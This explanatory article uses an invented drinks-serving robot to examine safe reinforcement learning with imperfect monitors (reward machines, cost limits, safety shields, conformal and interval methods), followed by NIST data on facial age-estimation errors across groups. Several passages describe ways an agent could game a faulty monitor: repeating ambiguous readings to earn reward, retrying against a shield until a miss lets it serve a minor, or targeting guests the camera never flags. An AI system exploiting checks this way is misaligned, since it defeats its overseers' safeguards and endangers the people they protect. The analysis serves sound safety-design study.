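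Parac, Ardon and colleagues also added artificial errors to a grid game in which the labels were otherwise almost perfect. The agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colours. When they flipped 2 per cent of the labels, the naive method's success rate fell from 99 per cent to 55 per cent. The method with constraints still reached 79 per cent.

### Learning the rule from noisy labels

In the cases so far, the host wrote the rule and the monitor only applied it. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, tried to learn the reward machine itself from unreliable sensors. The agent observes whether each episode ended in success, failure or neither, but must infer which sequence of events led to that outcome.

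The Prob-IRM method first converts each sensor reading into a probability, then draws several possible versions of each episode at random from those probabilities. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules, searches for the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's length plus a penalty for every example it fails to explain. A sequence that appears rarely carries a small penalty, so ILASP can treat it as a sensor error instead of adding a rule to account for it. The agent trains with the resulting machine, and ILASP learns a new one if the machine's predictions about how episodes end are wrong too often.

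The tests used a grid representing an office, with tasks such as fetching coffee and then going to a desk. At first, only the sensor for the first event was noisy, and its detections were right 90, 80 or 50 per cent of the time. Agents with learned machines mostly did as well as agents with handwritten ones, except at the higher noise levels on the harder tasks. When every relevant sensor was noisy, training at the 50 per cent level did not finish within 24 hours, and the lowest practical level was about 75 per cent.

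*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network policies and to a second game in which coloured balls move continuously. Detections were correct 100, 90 or 80 per cent of the time. Prob-IRM performed close to the handwritten machines in most cases. An older method that assumes every label is correct did well on most tasks without noise but worse with it.

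At 80 per cent, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but they began to struggle with four and did much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without any error falls exponentially as the sequence grows, which leaves too few such episodes to learn from.

The method tracks progress by independent updating, so it counts repeated readings as new evidence. In one example, the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so after one detection the agent is 65 per cent sure it has found one. If the agent stays where it is and gets the same reading twice more, its belief rises to 88 and then 96 per cent.

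This could matter more than it did for Li and colleagues' agents, because Prob-IRM also calculates the reward from the belief. An agent might earn reward by repeating an ambiguous reading until the machine counts the task as complete. Parac and colleagues report that the overestimation had minimal practical impact in their experiments. But when all the relevant sensors were noisy, belief in success rose gradually during an episode and could end it too early. The learned machine did better than the handwritten one in that test because its structure slowed this rise.

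The learned rule can also be incomplete. If the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, the method may learn "go to the office" and leave out the coffee, since nothing in the examples shows that the coffee matters. Similarly, if no guest at the training parties ever took a second drink, the learned machine could lack the one-drink limit. Parac and colleagues also show that the method can in theory alternate between two incomplete machines forever, though they consider this unlikely in practice.

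The test closest to a real camera replaced the artificial sensors with trained classifiers, which made both kinds of error on every type of event. Agents with learned machines did only slightly worse than agents with handwritten ones, but neither group reached full performance. Both versions of Prob-IRM also require certainty about how each episode ended. In the party example, someone would have to check after every round whether each guest had received one drink, because a monitor that confuses Clara with Dora cannot provide that information.

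## What changes when the monitor blocks actions or enforces a limit?

A robot that is penalized for serving wine to a guest labelled "minor" can still do so if the reward for delivering it exceeds the penalty. A host who wants firmer control can have the monitor count flagged events and keep the total under a limit, or have it act as a shield that blocks forbidden actions. Both designs rely on the same camera, but its errors cause different problems in each.

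### A limit on flagged events

Researchers call a learning problem with such a limit a *constrained Markov decision process*. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) defines it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a cost for each state and action and a maximum, d, for the expected total cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within d. At the party, the cost is 1 when the monitor flags a drink as alcohol served to a minor, and 0 otherwise.

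Training usually enforces the limit with a penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts as it learns. The algorithm subtracts the weight times the cost from the reward, raises the weight while the total cost is above d, and lowers it while the total is below d. It calculates the total from the monitor's flags rather than from actual violations.

The gap between the two follows from the definition. The formula here is a calculation for the party, not a result from the literature. Let A be the expected number of alcoholic drinks the robot serves to adults in an evening, and V the number it serves to minors. With a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, the limit becomes

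fA + (1 − m)V ≤ d

Suppose the limit d is 1, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent and the miss rate is 40 per cent. A robot that serves no alcohol to minors can serve it to only 20 adults, because that produces one false alarm on average (20 × 0.05). At a party with 80 adults, the other 60 get no alcohol. A robot that serves alcohol only to minors can do so 1.67 times on average before it reaches the limit (1/0.6), although the host meant to allow one violation.

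Under a limit, each random false alarm uses up part of the allowance, so these errors don't cancel out. If the host sets the limit at zero, the robot can satisfy it only by serving no alcohol. To let the robot serve all 80 adults, the host has to raise the limit to 4. But if only 40 adults come, their false alarms use up 2, and the robot can use the remaining 2 to serve about three drinks to minors.

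A robot that maximizes reward within its allowance chooses the drinks least likely to be flagged. On average, an adult's drink uses 0.05 of the allowance and a minor's uses 0.60, so the robot serves adults first. But if the camera flags minors under the dim lamp only 2 per cent of the time, the robot earns more reward by serving them before any adult. If the camera never flags them, their drinks use none of the allowance, and no limit will stop the robot from serving them.

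Under the same limit, the robot can serve more adults if false alarms always fall on the same people than if they are random. The invented party monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 80 adults. If those errors are random, a limit of 1 allows alcohol for 10 adults. If they depend entirely on the face, the robot can learn to serve the 72 adults whom the camera never flags, plus one of the other eight. It then refuses the remaining seven every time.

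The limit also applies to an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines safety by expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the limit. If a robot serves 20 adults an evening and the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it averages one flag per evening but gets two or more on about one evening in four.

### When the agent has to learn the cost

Designers often have to learn the cost function from examples, as they do when a classifier supplies the labels. Chirra and colleagues used coarse feedback. An evaluator watches a run, divides it into segments and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The program gives every moment in a segment that segment's label, then learns to flag any situation that has occurred more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

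If the evaluator makes no mistakes and the feedback covers every situation, the only errors the learned cost can make are false alarms. An unsafe situation never appears in a safe segment, so the program always flags it. The program also flags harmless situations that mostly occur alongside violations. For example, it would flag wine for 30-year-old Anna if she usually got it on evenings when 16-year-old Ben got wine too. Chirra and colleagues prove that any policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost.

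The drawback is that the agents become too cautious. In a task with a simulated car, agents that used the learned cost scored 9.4 on average, compared with 14.3 for the best run of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost. Raising the limit to allow for false alarms improved the results, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the total cost of those false alarms, which the designer doesn't know in advance. The simulated evaluator also made no errors. An evaluator who mistook Ben for an adult could teach the program that serving him wine is safe, and the proof would no longer hold.

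Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) directly tested the effect of wrong labels in *TraCeS*. Their method needs only a label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for each run, and estimates how much each step contributed to a rejection. They report that agents trained this way kept to the limit better than agents trained with comparable methods, including when the labels were noisy or inconsistent.

Even a little noise can distort the learned cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program learned costs from comparisons between runs. When 5 per cent of the comparisons were wrong, the distance between the learned and true cost distributions rose from 16.8 to 24.5 in a robot navigation task.

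One remedy is to keep some reliable labels out of training and use them only for checking. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses noisy preferences to score the agent's behaviour and separate labels to certify it. Reversing 30 per cent of the preferences made the scores less precise, but the certificate remained valid at every reversal rate tested. A host could similarly check the documents of a sample of guests and use the results only to test the finished policy.

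*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains agents mostly inside a learned simulator that predicts rewards and costs, but sets the penalty weight on cost using real episodes. If the simulator gets every cost wrong by the same factor, the weight adjusts to compensate. But if it predicts no cost for some kind of violation, raising the weight doesn't help, because the penalty for that violation stays at zero. At the party, the faulty camera would supply the "real" costs too, so even an error by a constant factor would go uncorrected.

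Too high a penalty also does harm. In one test in the video game StarCraft, Shmueli and Shperberg penalized agents for losing their own units. When they fixed the penalty weight at five times the level where losses and reward counted equally, the agents avoided combat and won no battles.

### How a shield chooses, and what a misread state does

A shield lists the permitted actions for each state. To draw up the list, a program needs a model of how actions change the state. For each action, it calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if that probability is at most λ, a threshold the designer chooses.

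Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a guarantee for an agent that always knows the true state. If it keeps to the permitted actions and never runs out of them, its probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ

With a λ of 0.01 and 20 steps, that is about 18 per cent.

The proof assumes that the shield looks up the true state. If the camera mistakes Ben for an adult, the shield looks up the actions for an adult and lets the robot serve him wine. A stricter λ doesn't prevent this, because the error happens before the lookup.

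Under a shield, a robot may be able to exploit random misses by retrying. Suppose the camera misses 20 per cent of minors, with a fresh error each time, and a blocked attempt delays the robot only briefly. A robot that tries three times to serve the same minor has a 49 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one that tries ten times has an 89 per cent chance. A penalty for every flagged attempt would discourage this. The host could also set the shield to keep blocking anyone it has already refused, but then one random false alarm would deny an adult alcohol for the rest of the evening.

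A designer can reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 5,792 examples to identify unsafe robot positions. When training gave misses a weight of at least 6.92, the classifier missed none of the unsafe examples but labelled more safe positions unsafe. This result applies only to the training examples.

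A shield can also enforce a limit. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget and uses a shield to keep its expected cost within it. The shield relies on a learned estimate of future costs, and the paper's bound on the agent's cost during training depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Prediction sets instead of single labels

Scarbro and colleagues try to make the shield more restrictive when the classifier's label is uncertain. They use *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single label with a set of plausible labels. Tests on calibration examples with known labels determine how large the sets must be to contain the true label at a chosen rate, say 95 per cent. The shield then permits an action only if it is safe for every label in the set. At the party, the shield permits wine if the set is {adult}, but only juice if it is {adult,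 minor}.

The 95 per cent is an average over all new examples from the same source as the calibration examples. If one guest in five is a minor, the sets could contain the right label for every adult but only 75 per cent of minors and still reach 95 per cent. The host's miss rate for minors would then be at least 25 per cent, even though the certificate was correct.

The formula 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ doesn't extend to this shield. Scarbro and colleagues wanted to guarantee at least that each permitted action is safe with the chosen probability, assuming perfect perception afterwards. That guarantee would hold if the calibration examples came from the situations the shielded agent meets, but the shield changes where the agent goes and so what it sees. They suggest collecting new examples with the shield in place and recalibrating, but leave this, and any guarantee for a whole run, to future work.

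Their case study used a small wheeled robot in a simulator to stand in for an aeroplane following the centre line of a taxiway. They collected 5,500 camera images and used 15 per cent of them for calibration. The classifier had to distinguish 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and the robot could go left, right or straight on. They calculated the probabilities of failure and success for runs of up to 30 steps, using sets of states meant to include the true one 95, 99 or 99.5 per cent of the time.

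Larger sets made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but they often contained states that required opposite actions. The shield then blocked every action, and the run ended in what the researchers call a *stuck* state. At the 95 per cent level, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than with a shield that used single labels, but at higher levels it completed fewer.

The aeroplane has to keep moving, whereas a robot at a party can stop, although the guest then gets no drink. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that an agent with no permitted action could take another reading or call a person. At the party, another photograph would help if the error was random, and a document check would help even if it wasn't.

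### Intervals for the error rates

A prediction set treats a remote possibility the same as a likely one and does not use earlier readings. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses earlier readings to track the probability of each possible state. It also allows for uncertainty in the camera's error rates.

The method starts by counting how often the camera gives each label for each true state. In the invented party table, the camera missed 4 of 20 minors, a miss rate of 20 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 44 per cent. It raised false alarms for 8 of 80 adults, a rate of 10 per cent with an interval of about 4 to 19 per cent. Intervals calculated this way both contain the true rates at least 90 per cent of the time.

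Suppose the camera labels a new guest "adult", and the host knows that one guest in five is a minor. The probability that the guest is an adult is 95 per cent with the measured rates, but only 88 per cent with the least favourable rates in the intervals. If the shield requires 90 per cent, it permits wine when it uses the measured rates and blocks it when it uses the least favourable ones.

Scarbro and Mangal's strictest shield carries the whole range of beliefs forward from step to step and permits an action only if it is safe enough under all of them. They prove that, with a probability of at least λ, the calibration data produce a shield that keeps the agent safe for H steps with a probability of at least

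(βγ)ᴴ

Here λ is the chance that all the intervals contain the true error rates. The earlier formula used λ for a threshold. The shield requires certainty β that an action is allowed, and γ is the chance that an allowed action keeps the agent safe.

The guarantee weakens quickly as H grows. With β at 0.95, γ at 1 and 20 deliveries, it guarantees only a 36 per cent chance of an evening without a violation. Raising that to 99 per cent would require the shield to be 99.95 per cent certain before each delivery. Every guest would then get juice, because a single "adult" label from the party camera never gives that much certainty.

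Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs each. TaxiNet is a version of the taxiing task that uses error rates from real data. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid with 50 states but receives only three readings. CartPole is the pole-balancing task. In Refuel, an agent must avoid hitting obstacles or running out of fuel, but can't see when either is close. The table shows the percentage of runs that failed, got stuck or finished safely, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures.

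| Task | Latest reading only | One belief, measured rates | Sample of possible beliefs | Full range of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| Obstacle | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 |
| CartPole | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | Too slow to run |
| Refuel | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 100 / 0 | Too slow to run |

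In CartPole, one reading almost identifies the state, so all the shields did about equally well. In TaxiNet and Obstacle, shields that used the full range of beliefs prevented about 10 more failures per 100 runs than shields that used a single belief, but more runs got stuck. With the single-belief shield at a slightly looser setting, 63 per cent of TaxiNet runs finished safely and almost none got stuck, but 36 per cent failed. Even with the most cautious belief-based shield, a quarter of TaxiNet runs failed. Scarbro and Mangal think this was because the readings left too many states possible.

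They also compared their shields with the conformal one, using the simulated camera data from the earlier study. At the 99.5 per cent level, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. At 95 per cent it never got stuck, but it failed in 75 per cent. The single-belief shield did better than the conformal shield at either level, finishing 38 per cent of runs safely.

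The interval method also fails when an error persists, because the belief update assumes that the camera's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the camera repeats its mistake and labels Ben "adult" a second time, even the least favourable error rates put the probability that he is an adult at 93 per cent, and the shield permits wine. The same problem arises with the repeated photographs in Li and colleagues' analysis.

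### When the guests differ from the calibration data

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways the world can differ from the calibration data. The mix of states can change while the camera's error rate for each state stays the same, or the error rates can change.

A change in the mix of adults and minors alone can break the conformal guarantee. In the earlier example, the sets contained the right label for all adults and 75 per cent of minors. If half the guests are minors, overall coverage falls from 95 to 87.5 per cent, even though the camera performs just as well on each group.

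The intervals remain correct in that case, because the researchers estimate them separately for each true state. But the method also assumes a correct model of how states arise, which at a party includes the share of minors among new guests. If the shield still uses a share of one in five when the true share is one in two, it will calculate a 95 per cent probability that a guest labelled "adult" is an adult. At the measured error rates, the correct probability is 82 per cent.

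If the camera makes more errors on the new guests, for instance because they belong to a group it classifies less accurately, either guarantee may fail. An interval of 6 to 44 per cent would still cover a miss rate of 30 per cent among the new guests, but only because it happens to be wide. Calibrating the camera on more people unlike the new guests would narrow the interval without making the shield safer for them. If the host had calibrated it on 2,000 minors and found 400 misses, the interval would run from about 18 to 22 per cent and would not cover the 30 per cent rate.

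### What a penalty teaches and a shield prevents

Each design responds differently to the same wrong label. The table assumes a workable penalty, a robot that recognises guests by their seats, and a shield that neither penalises the robot nor keeps a record of the actions it blocks.

| Error | Penalty | Limit | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult always read as a minor | The robot learns not to serve alcohol | Each drink uses a full flag | Refuses every time |
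| Adult sometimes misread | The robot still serves alcohol | Each drink uses part of the allowance | Refuses some attempts |
| Minor always read as an adult | The robot serves alcohol | Drinks use no allowance | Permits every attempt |
| Minor sometimes misread | The robot learns not to serve alcohol | The robot may serve alcohol with spare allowance | Permits some attempts |

Anna ends up without wine under either a penalty or a shield, but the shield blocks her first glass, while a penalty takes effect only after the robot has served her several times. With a perfect camera, the shield would stop blocking her wine at once, but the robot would not immediately lose the habit it learned from penalties.

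The shield keeps this advantage only if the robot trained without it. Scarbro and colleagues note that a designer can use a shield to restrict an agent during training, then remove it or keep it. A robot that trains under the faulty shield never earns a reward for bringing Anna wine, so it may come to prefer bringing her juice, and a new camera alone would not change that. If the host removes the shield after training, only the robot's policy can keep it from serving wine to minors at the next party, and the robot has never been fined for doing so.

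## How often is age misjudged, and for whom?

Anna and Ben are invented, and so are most of the error rates in the party examples. For age, NIST has measured error rates by running age-estimation software on about 11 million photographs of people of known age. On good photographs, the share of 17-year-olds whom the software judges to be 25 or older ranges from about 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent, depending on the algorithm, and is usually higher for girls than for boys.

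### From a face to a verdict

A typical system works in four steps, as Rijo explains in *Explaining facial age estimation* (2026). Software finds the face in the picture and checks that it belongs to a live person, not a printed photo or a replayed video. A neural network then estimates the person's age in years from the pixels, and a rule compares that estimate with a threshold and returns yes or no.

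Training adjusts the network's weights until its age estimates are close to the known ages of people in photographs. The network does not need to identify anyone, and the system can delete the picture afterwards.

The estimate may come with a margin of error, such as 25 years give or take two, but the yes-or-no rule usually doesn't use it. With a threshold of 25, a guest whose estimated age is 24.9 gets the same label as one whose estimated age is 12. A developer could also train a network to answer yes or no directly. NIST's test allows for this, but Hanaoka and colleagues found this worked no better than estimating the age and comparing it with the threshold.

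A monitor's age-estimation software also won't reliably reject a bad picture. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that a deep neural network will process any array of pixels, whatever it depicts. In most of their tests, the algorithms failed to return an age for fewer than one photograph in a thousand.

### What NIST tests

The August 2025 edition of NIST's report covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers. The photographs come from four government collections:

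| Collection | Photographs | Source | Main use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consulates in Mexico | Comparison with 2014 |
| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices | Thresholds and region of birth |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcams at US border crossings | Effect of poor images |
| Mugshots | 1.5 million | US police, after arrests | Accuracy on standardised photographs |

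This study tests software on stored pictures rather than in the field. It doesn't cover disguises, cosmetics or live sessions in which a person can try again.

NIST's main measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance in years between estimated and true age. An estimate five years too high and one five years too low both count as errors of five years. For age checks, NIST also reports miss and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

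The main report counts only people below the legal limit as false positives, but NIST's online report cards use the term more broadly. NIST's *daon_001*, an April 2026 card for an algorithm by the company Daon, defines a false positive as any case where the estimate reaches a given age above the person's true age. A 20-year-old who passes at a threshold of 25 is therefore a false positive, even though the host wants that result where the drinking age is 18 and it is an error only where the drinking age is 21.

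### Average error since 2014

According to NIST, the best algorithm in 2014 estimated age to within five years for 67 per cent of people, with a mean absolute error of 4.27 years. On the same visa photographs, Incode's algorithm, the best of the six in the 2024 report, had an error of 3.08 years. By August 2025, Regula's algorithm had the lowest error, at 2.58 years.

Progress was uneven. Nine of the 33 algorithms in the 2025 edition had a larger average error than the most accurate algorithm from 2014. Even the best of the 2025 algorithms was more accurate than the 2014 one on only about two-thirds of photographs, so a better algorithm can still estimate a particular guest's age less accurately.

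Thirty of the 33 overestimated age on average, Incode's by 1.48 years and Regula's by 1.18. Under a minimum-age rule, overestimation is the more dangerous error because it can let through people who are too young.

Errors tend to grow with age. The most accurate algorithm was off by an average of about four months for babies under one and 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. An algorithm from Youverse was off by an average of 12.3 years for women aged 51 to 80 in the application photographs. Most of this error doesn't matter to a host who only cares about a limit of 18, because the host can still serve wine to a 60-year-old whose age is estimated as 48.

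Teenagers close in age are hard to tell apart, even though errors are smaller for young people. Rijo reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sees far fewer products that can separate a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can separate a child from an adult. One of the better algorithms, from Idemia, had an average error of 1.7 years for boys of 14 to 17. By a rough calculation, if those errors follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 15 would misclassify about a third of boys who had just turned 14 and about a third of those who had just turned 16.

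### What an error of three years does near the limit

The same kind of calculation shows what an average error means for a drinks robot. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, the standard bell curve, centred on the true age. The mean absolute error is then the standard deviation σ times √(2/π), so an error of 3.08 years gives

σ = 3.08 × √(π/2) ≈ 3.86 years

(The standard deviations in NIST's tables are smaller, because they describe the spread of the absolute errors.)

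With a threshold of 18, a guest who has just turned 17 passes if the estimate is at least one year too high. One year is 0.26 standard deviations, so this happens about 40 per cent of the time if errors follow a bell curve. A guest who has just turned 20 fails if the estimate is more than two years too low, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. With a buffer threshold of 25, the 17-year-old passes only if the estimate is at least eight years too high, and the 20-year-old only if it is at least five years too high.

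| | Average error 3.08 years | Average error 2.58 years |
|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old passes at 18 | 40% | 38% |
| 20-year-old refused at 18 | 30% | 27% |
| 17-year-old passes at 25 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 20-year-old needs another check at 25 | 90% | 94% |

In the last row, the more accurate software flags more 20-year-olds for another check because it more often correctly estimates that they are under 25. They benefit from the accuracy only if the operator lowers the threshold, and even then only slightly. With the lower error, a threshold of 23.7 would stop 17-year-olds as effectively as a threshold of 25 did before, but 87 per cent of 20-year-olds would still need another check.

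A shop can check further by asking for a document, but a learning robot may have no such check, and then the buffer changes what it learns. The detection margin J between the 17-year-old and the 20-year-old is 0.30 at a threshold of 18 but only 0.08 at 25. Suppose the monitor fines the robot for each alcoholic drink it serves to someone who looks under 25. By the earlier formula, the robot will serve the 20-year-old and refuse the 17-year-old only if the fine is between 1.02 and 1.11 times what it gains by serving alcohol. Almost any fine that protects the minor therefore also teaches the robot to refuse the young adult. The false-alarm rate for a 30-year-old is much lower, at about 10 per cent.

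These percentages assume one reading per person. If a person's face causes the error, a 17-year-old who passes for 25 once may pass every time.

### Where the bell curve fails

NIST's measured rates show how far we can trust the example. The table gives the share of people in the application photographs who pass at a threshold of 25, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth.

| True age | Bell curve, error 3.08 | Incode, 2023 | Regula, 2025 | Idemia, 2025 |
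|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 17.1% | 12.0% | 10.2% |

Of the 33 algorithms, only the newer one from Idemia did as well for 17-year-olds as the curve predicts. The median algorithm let through 7.8 per cent of 17-year-olds, and the worst, from Hangzhuo AIlu, let through 52 per cent.

Incode is the fairest comparison, because the 3.08 figure comes from Incode. Its 17-year-olds passed more than twice as often as the curve predicts, and two simplifications explain most of the gap. The example assumes no bias, but Incode's estimates were on average 1.48 years too high on the visa photographs. The example also uses someone on their 17th birthday, but 17-year-olds are about 17 and a half on average. Correcting both, and narrowing the curve slightly to keep the average error at 3.08, raises the prediction to about 4.5 per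 cent.

The same corrections do not make the curve accurate for Regula. Its average error for people aged 18 to 24 in these photographs was only 2.2 years, so a corrected curve predicts that about 0.5 per cent of 17-year-olds will pass, but the measured rate was 2.4 per cent. Large errors were more common than a single bell curve predicts, partly because the algorithm did much worse for some groups than for others. Hanaoka also warns that error distributions can be lopsided. The curve therefore predicts results close to the limit reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the rare large errors that a buffer is meant to stop.

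### When one group looks two years older

Suppose the software makes the same errors as before but adds two years to everyone in one group, or takes two years off.

| | No bias | Two years too old | Two years too young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old passes at 18 | 40% | 60% | 22% |
| 20-year-old refused at 18 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| 17-year-old passes at 25 | 1.9% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| 20-year-old needs another check at 25 | 90% | 78% | 97% |

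If the software overestimates a group's ages, more of its minors pass as adults and lose protection, while fewer of its young adults are mistaken for minors. If it underestimates them, the reverse happens. The same bias therefore makes both miss rates and false-alarm rates unequal across groups, and a single threshold cannot correct the errors for both groups.

The average error barely reflects any of this. For the group that looks two years too old, the miss rate at 25 triples, but the average error rises only from 3.08 to about 3.5 years. If one person in ten belongs to that group, the average error for everybody rises to only 3.12 years.

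Averages over age groups also hide large differences. At a threshold of 25, Regula's algorithm flagged 12.6 per cent of adults for another check, but 88 per cent of 20-year-olds. The overall figure is much lower because NIST gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and most people in that range look much older than 25.

NIST also publishes a combined miss rate that weights minors by how likely they are to try to get past the check. NIST assumes that 60 per cent of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1 per cent of 13-year-olds, a model that Hanaoka and colleagues call ad hoc. The published totals don't seem to follow from this model. If the age groups are equally large, 17-year-olds carry about 64 per cent of the weight, and 11 per cent of them got past Yoti's 2023 algorithm with the threshold at 25. They alone should contribute 7 percentage points, but the published total is 2.9 per cent.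 The rates for single ages are safer to use.

### Girls, boys and regions of birth

For 30 of the 33 algorithms, girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely than boys of the same age to pass at 25. The exceptions were Daon's algorithm and both of Neurotechnology's. With Yoti's algorithm from July 2025, 5.6 per cent of the girls and 0.8 per cent of the boys passed.

NIST has no reliable record of ethnicity for these people, so it uses region of birth as a stand-in. It doesn't measure skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because software may react to many other features, such as the shape of the jaw or the eyebrows. The comparison covers 34 countries in six regions of Africa, Asia and eastern Europe, with no figures for people born in western Europe or the Americas.

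The next table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds who passed at 25 in three of those regions. The margins of error reach about 5 points for the smaller groups.

| Algorithm | East African girls | East African boys | East Asian girls | East Asian boys | East European girls | East European boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology, October 2023 | 39 | 76 | 24 | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology, July 2024 | 8 | 12 | 26 | 37 | 14 | 6 |
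| Dermalog, January 2025 | 11 | 7 | 29 | 5 | 31 | 6 |
| Innovatrics, June 2025 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Regula, July 2025 | 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

The group misjudged most often varies by supplier and even by version. Dermalog's algorithm passed East European girls most often, while Innovatrics' passed East African girls most often. A host therefore can't protect guests by learning which one group the technology misjudges most.

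Neurotechnology's first algorithm let through 84 per cent of 17-year-old West African boys. Its second version, nine months later, let through 10 per cent. The rate for East Asian boys barely changed between versions, going from 36 to 37 per cent.

Whether the gaps between regions have narrowed depends partly on how they are measured. NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which rises with relative differences in miss rates. For 17-year-old boys, Neurotechnology's first algorithm had a coefficient of 0.45, with miss rates from 6 to 84 per cent. Idemia's 2025 algorithm had a higher coefficient, 0.75, although its miss rates ranged only from 0 to 3 per cent. The gap in percentage points had almost closed, but the remaining misses fell mostly on West Africans.

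### What changed in 2026

NIST's latest figures continue the trend. In May 2024, miss rates at a threshold of 25 ranged from 4.7 to 35.3 per cent, according to *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*, a report on the trade news site Biometric Update. Those two figures match NIST's rates for 17-year-olds, so later ones should be comparable. The best rate was 1.9 per cent in August 2025. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that it was 1.7 per cent by 15 May 2026, for a new algorithm from Dermalog. The margin of error was 1 percentage point either way, so the fall from 1.9 to 1.7 per cent may not be a real improvement in the best rate. Dermalog's own rate certainly improved, as its previous version had missed 15 per cent.

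Biometric Update also found that differences between groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms. In Hanaoka's slides from April 2025, average errors ranged from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 for East African women, apparently among the leading algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, an algorithm that the company ROC submitted in February 2026 had the lowest error of any algorithm for West African men (2.5 years), West African women (2.9) and South Asian women (2.5).

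So the best software has improved most visibly for people whose ages earlier versions estimated poorly. The difference between women and men has been more persistent, and remains even in ROC's figures for West Africa. These figures are average errors, which are a poor guide to how many 17-year-olds pass for 25. NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo.

### Worse pictures, more misses

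The photographs in these comparisons are probably better than any a party camera would take. People photographed at an immigration office face the camera against a plain background with their glasses off. At the border, an officer points a webcam at a traveller whose head may be turned, often against a bright background that leaves the face dark in the picture.

For 26 of the 33 algorithms, more girls of 14 to 17 passed at 25 in the border photographs than in the application photographs. The size of the effect varied widely:

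| Algorithm | Application photographs | Border photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Jumio, 2024 | 8.8% | 42.9% |
| Yoti, July 2025 | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| Regula, July 2025 | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Idemia, June 2025 | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Facial expressions and accessories also affect age estimates. NIST ran the software on each frame of a one-minute phone video of one of its researchers, Patrick Grother. The estimates fluctuated even while Grother sat almost still, and fluctuated more when Grother talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher when Grother wore thick-rimmed glasses.

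If the camera tended to make people look older while they were talking, a robot could learn to serve them drinks mid-conversation, just as it could learn to favour the table under the dim lamp. NIST's test involves no learning agent, so it can't measure how often this would happen.

### Why there is no single best algorithm

The ranking of ROC's two older algorithms depends on the measure used. On the visa photographs, the 2023 version had the smaller average error, 3.81 years against 4.55 for its successor. But on the application photographs, with the threshold set at 25, the 2023 version let through 10.3 per cent of 17-year-olds, compared with 6.8 per cent for the successor.

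A low false-alarm rate can mislead in the same way. Viante's algorithm flagged the fewest adults for another check, 3.6 per cent at a threshold of 25, but it did so by overestimating ages, and it let through 37 per cent of 17-year-olds. In a teen chat room meant to keep adults out, overestimating ages would help catch adults but would shut out more teenagers.

The leading vendor changes from one NIST table to the next. In 2025, Yoti had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, and Idemia had the lowest miss rate in one of NIST's other tests (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*). In January 2026, Regula led the comparison by region of birth, Innovatrics led on mugshots, and Yoti led a new table that sorts photographs by resolution (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*).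 Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, adds that the ranking also depends on the threshold and on how much weight each age gets.

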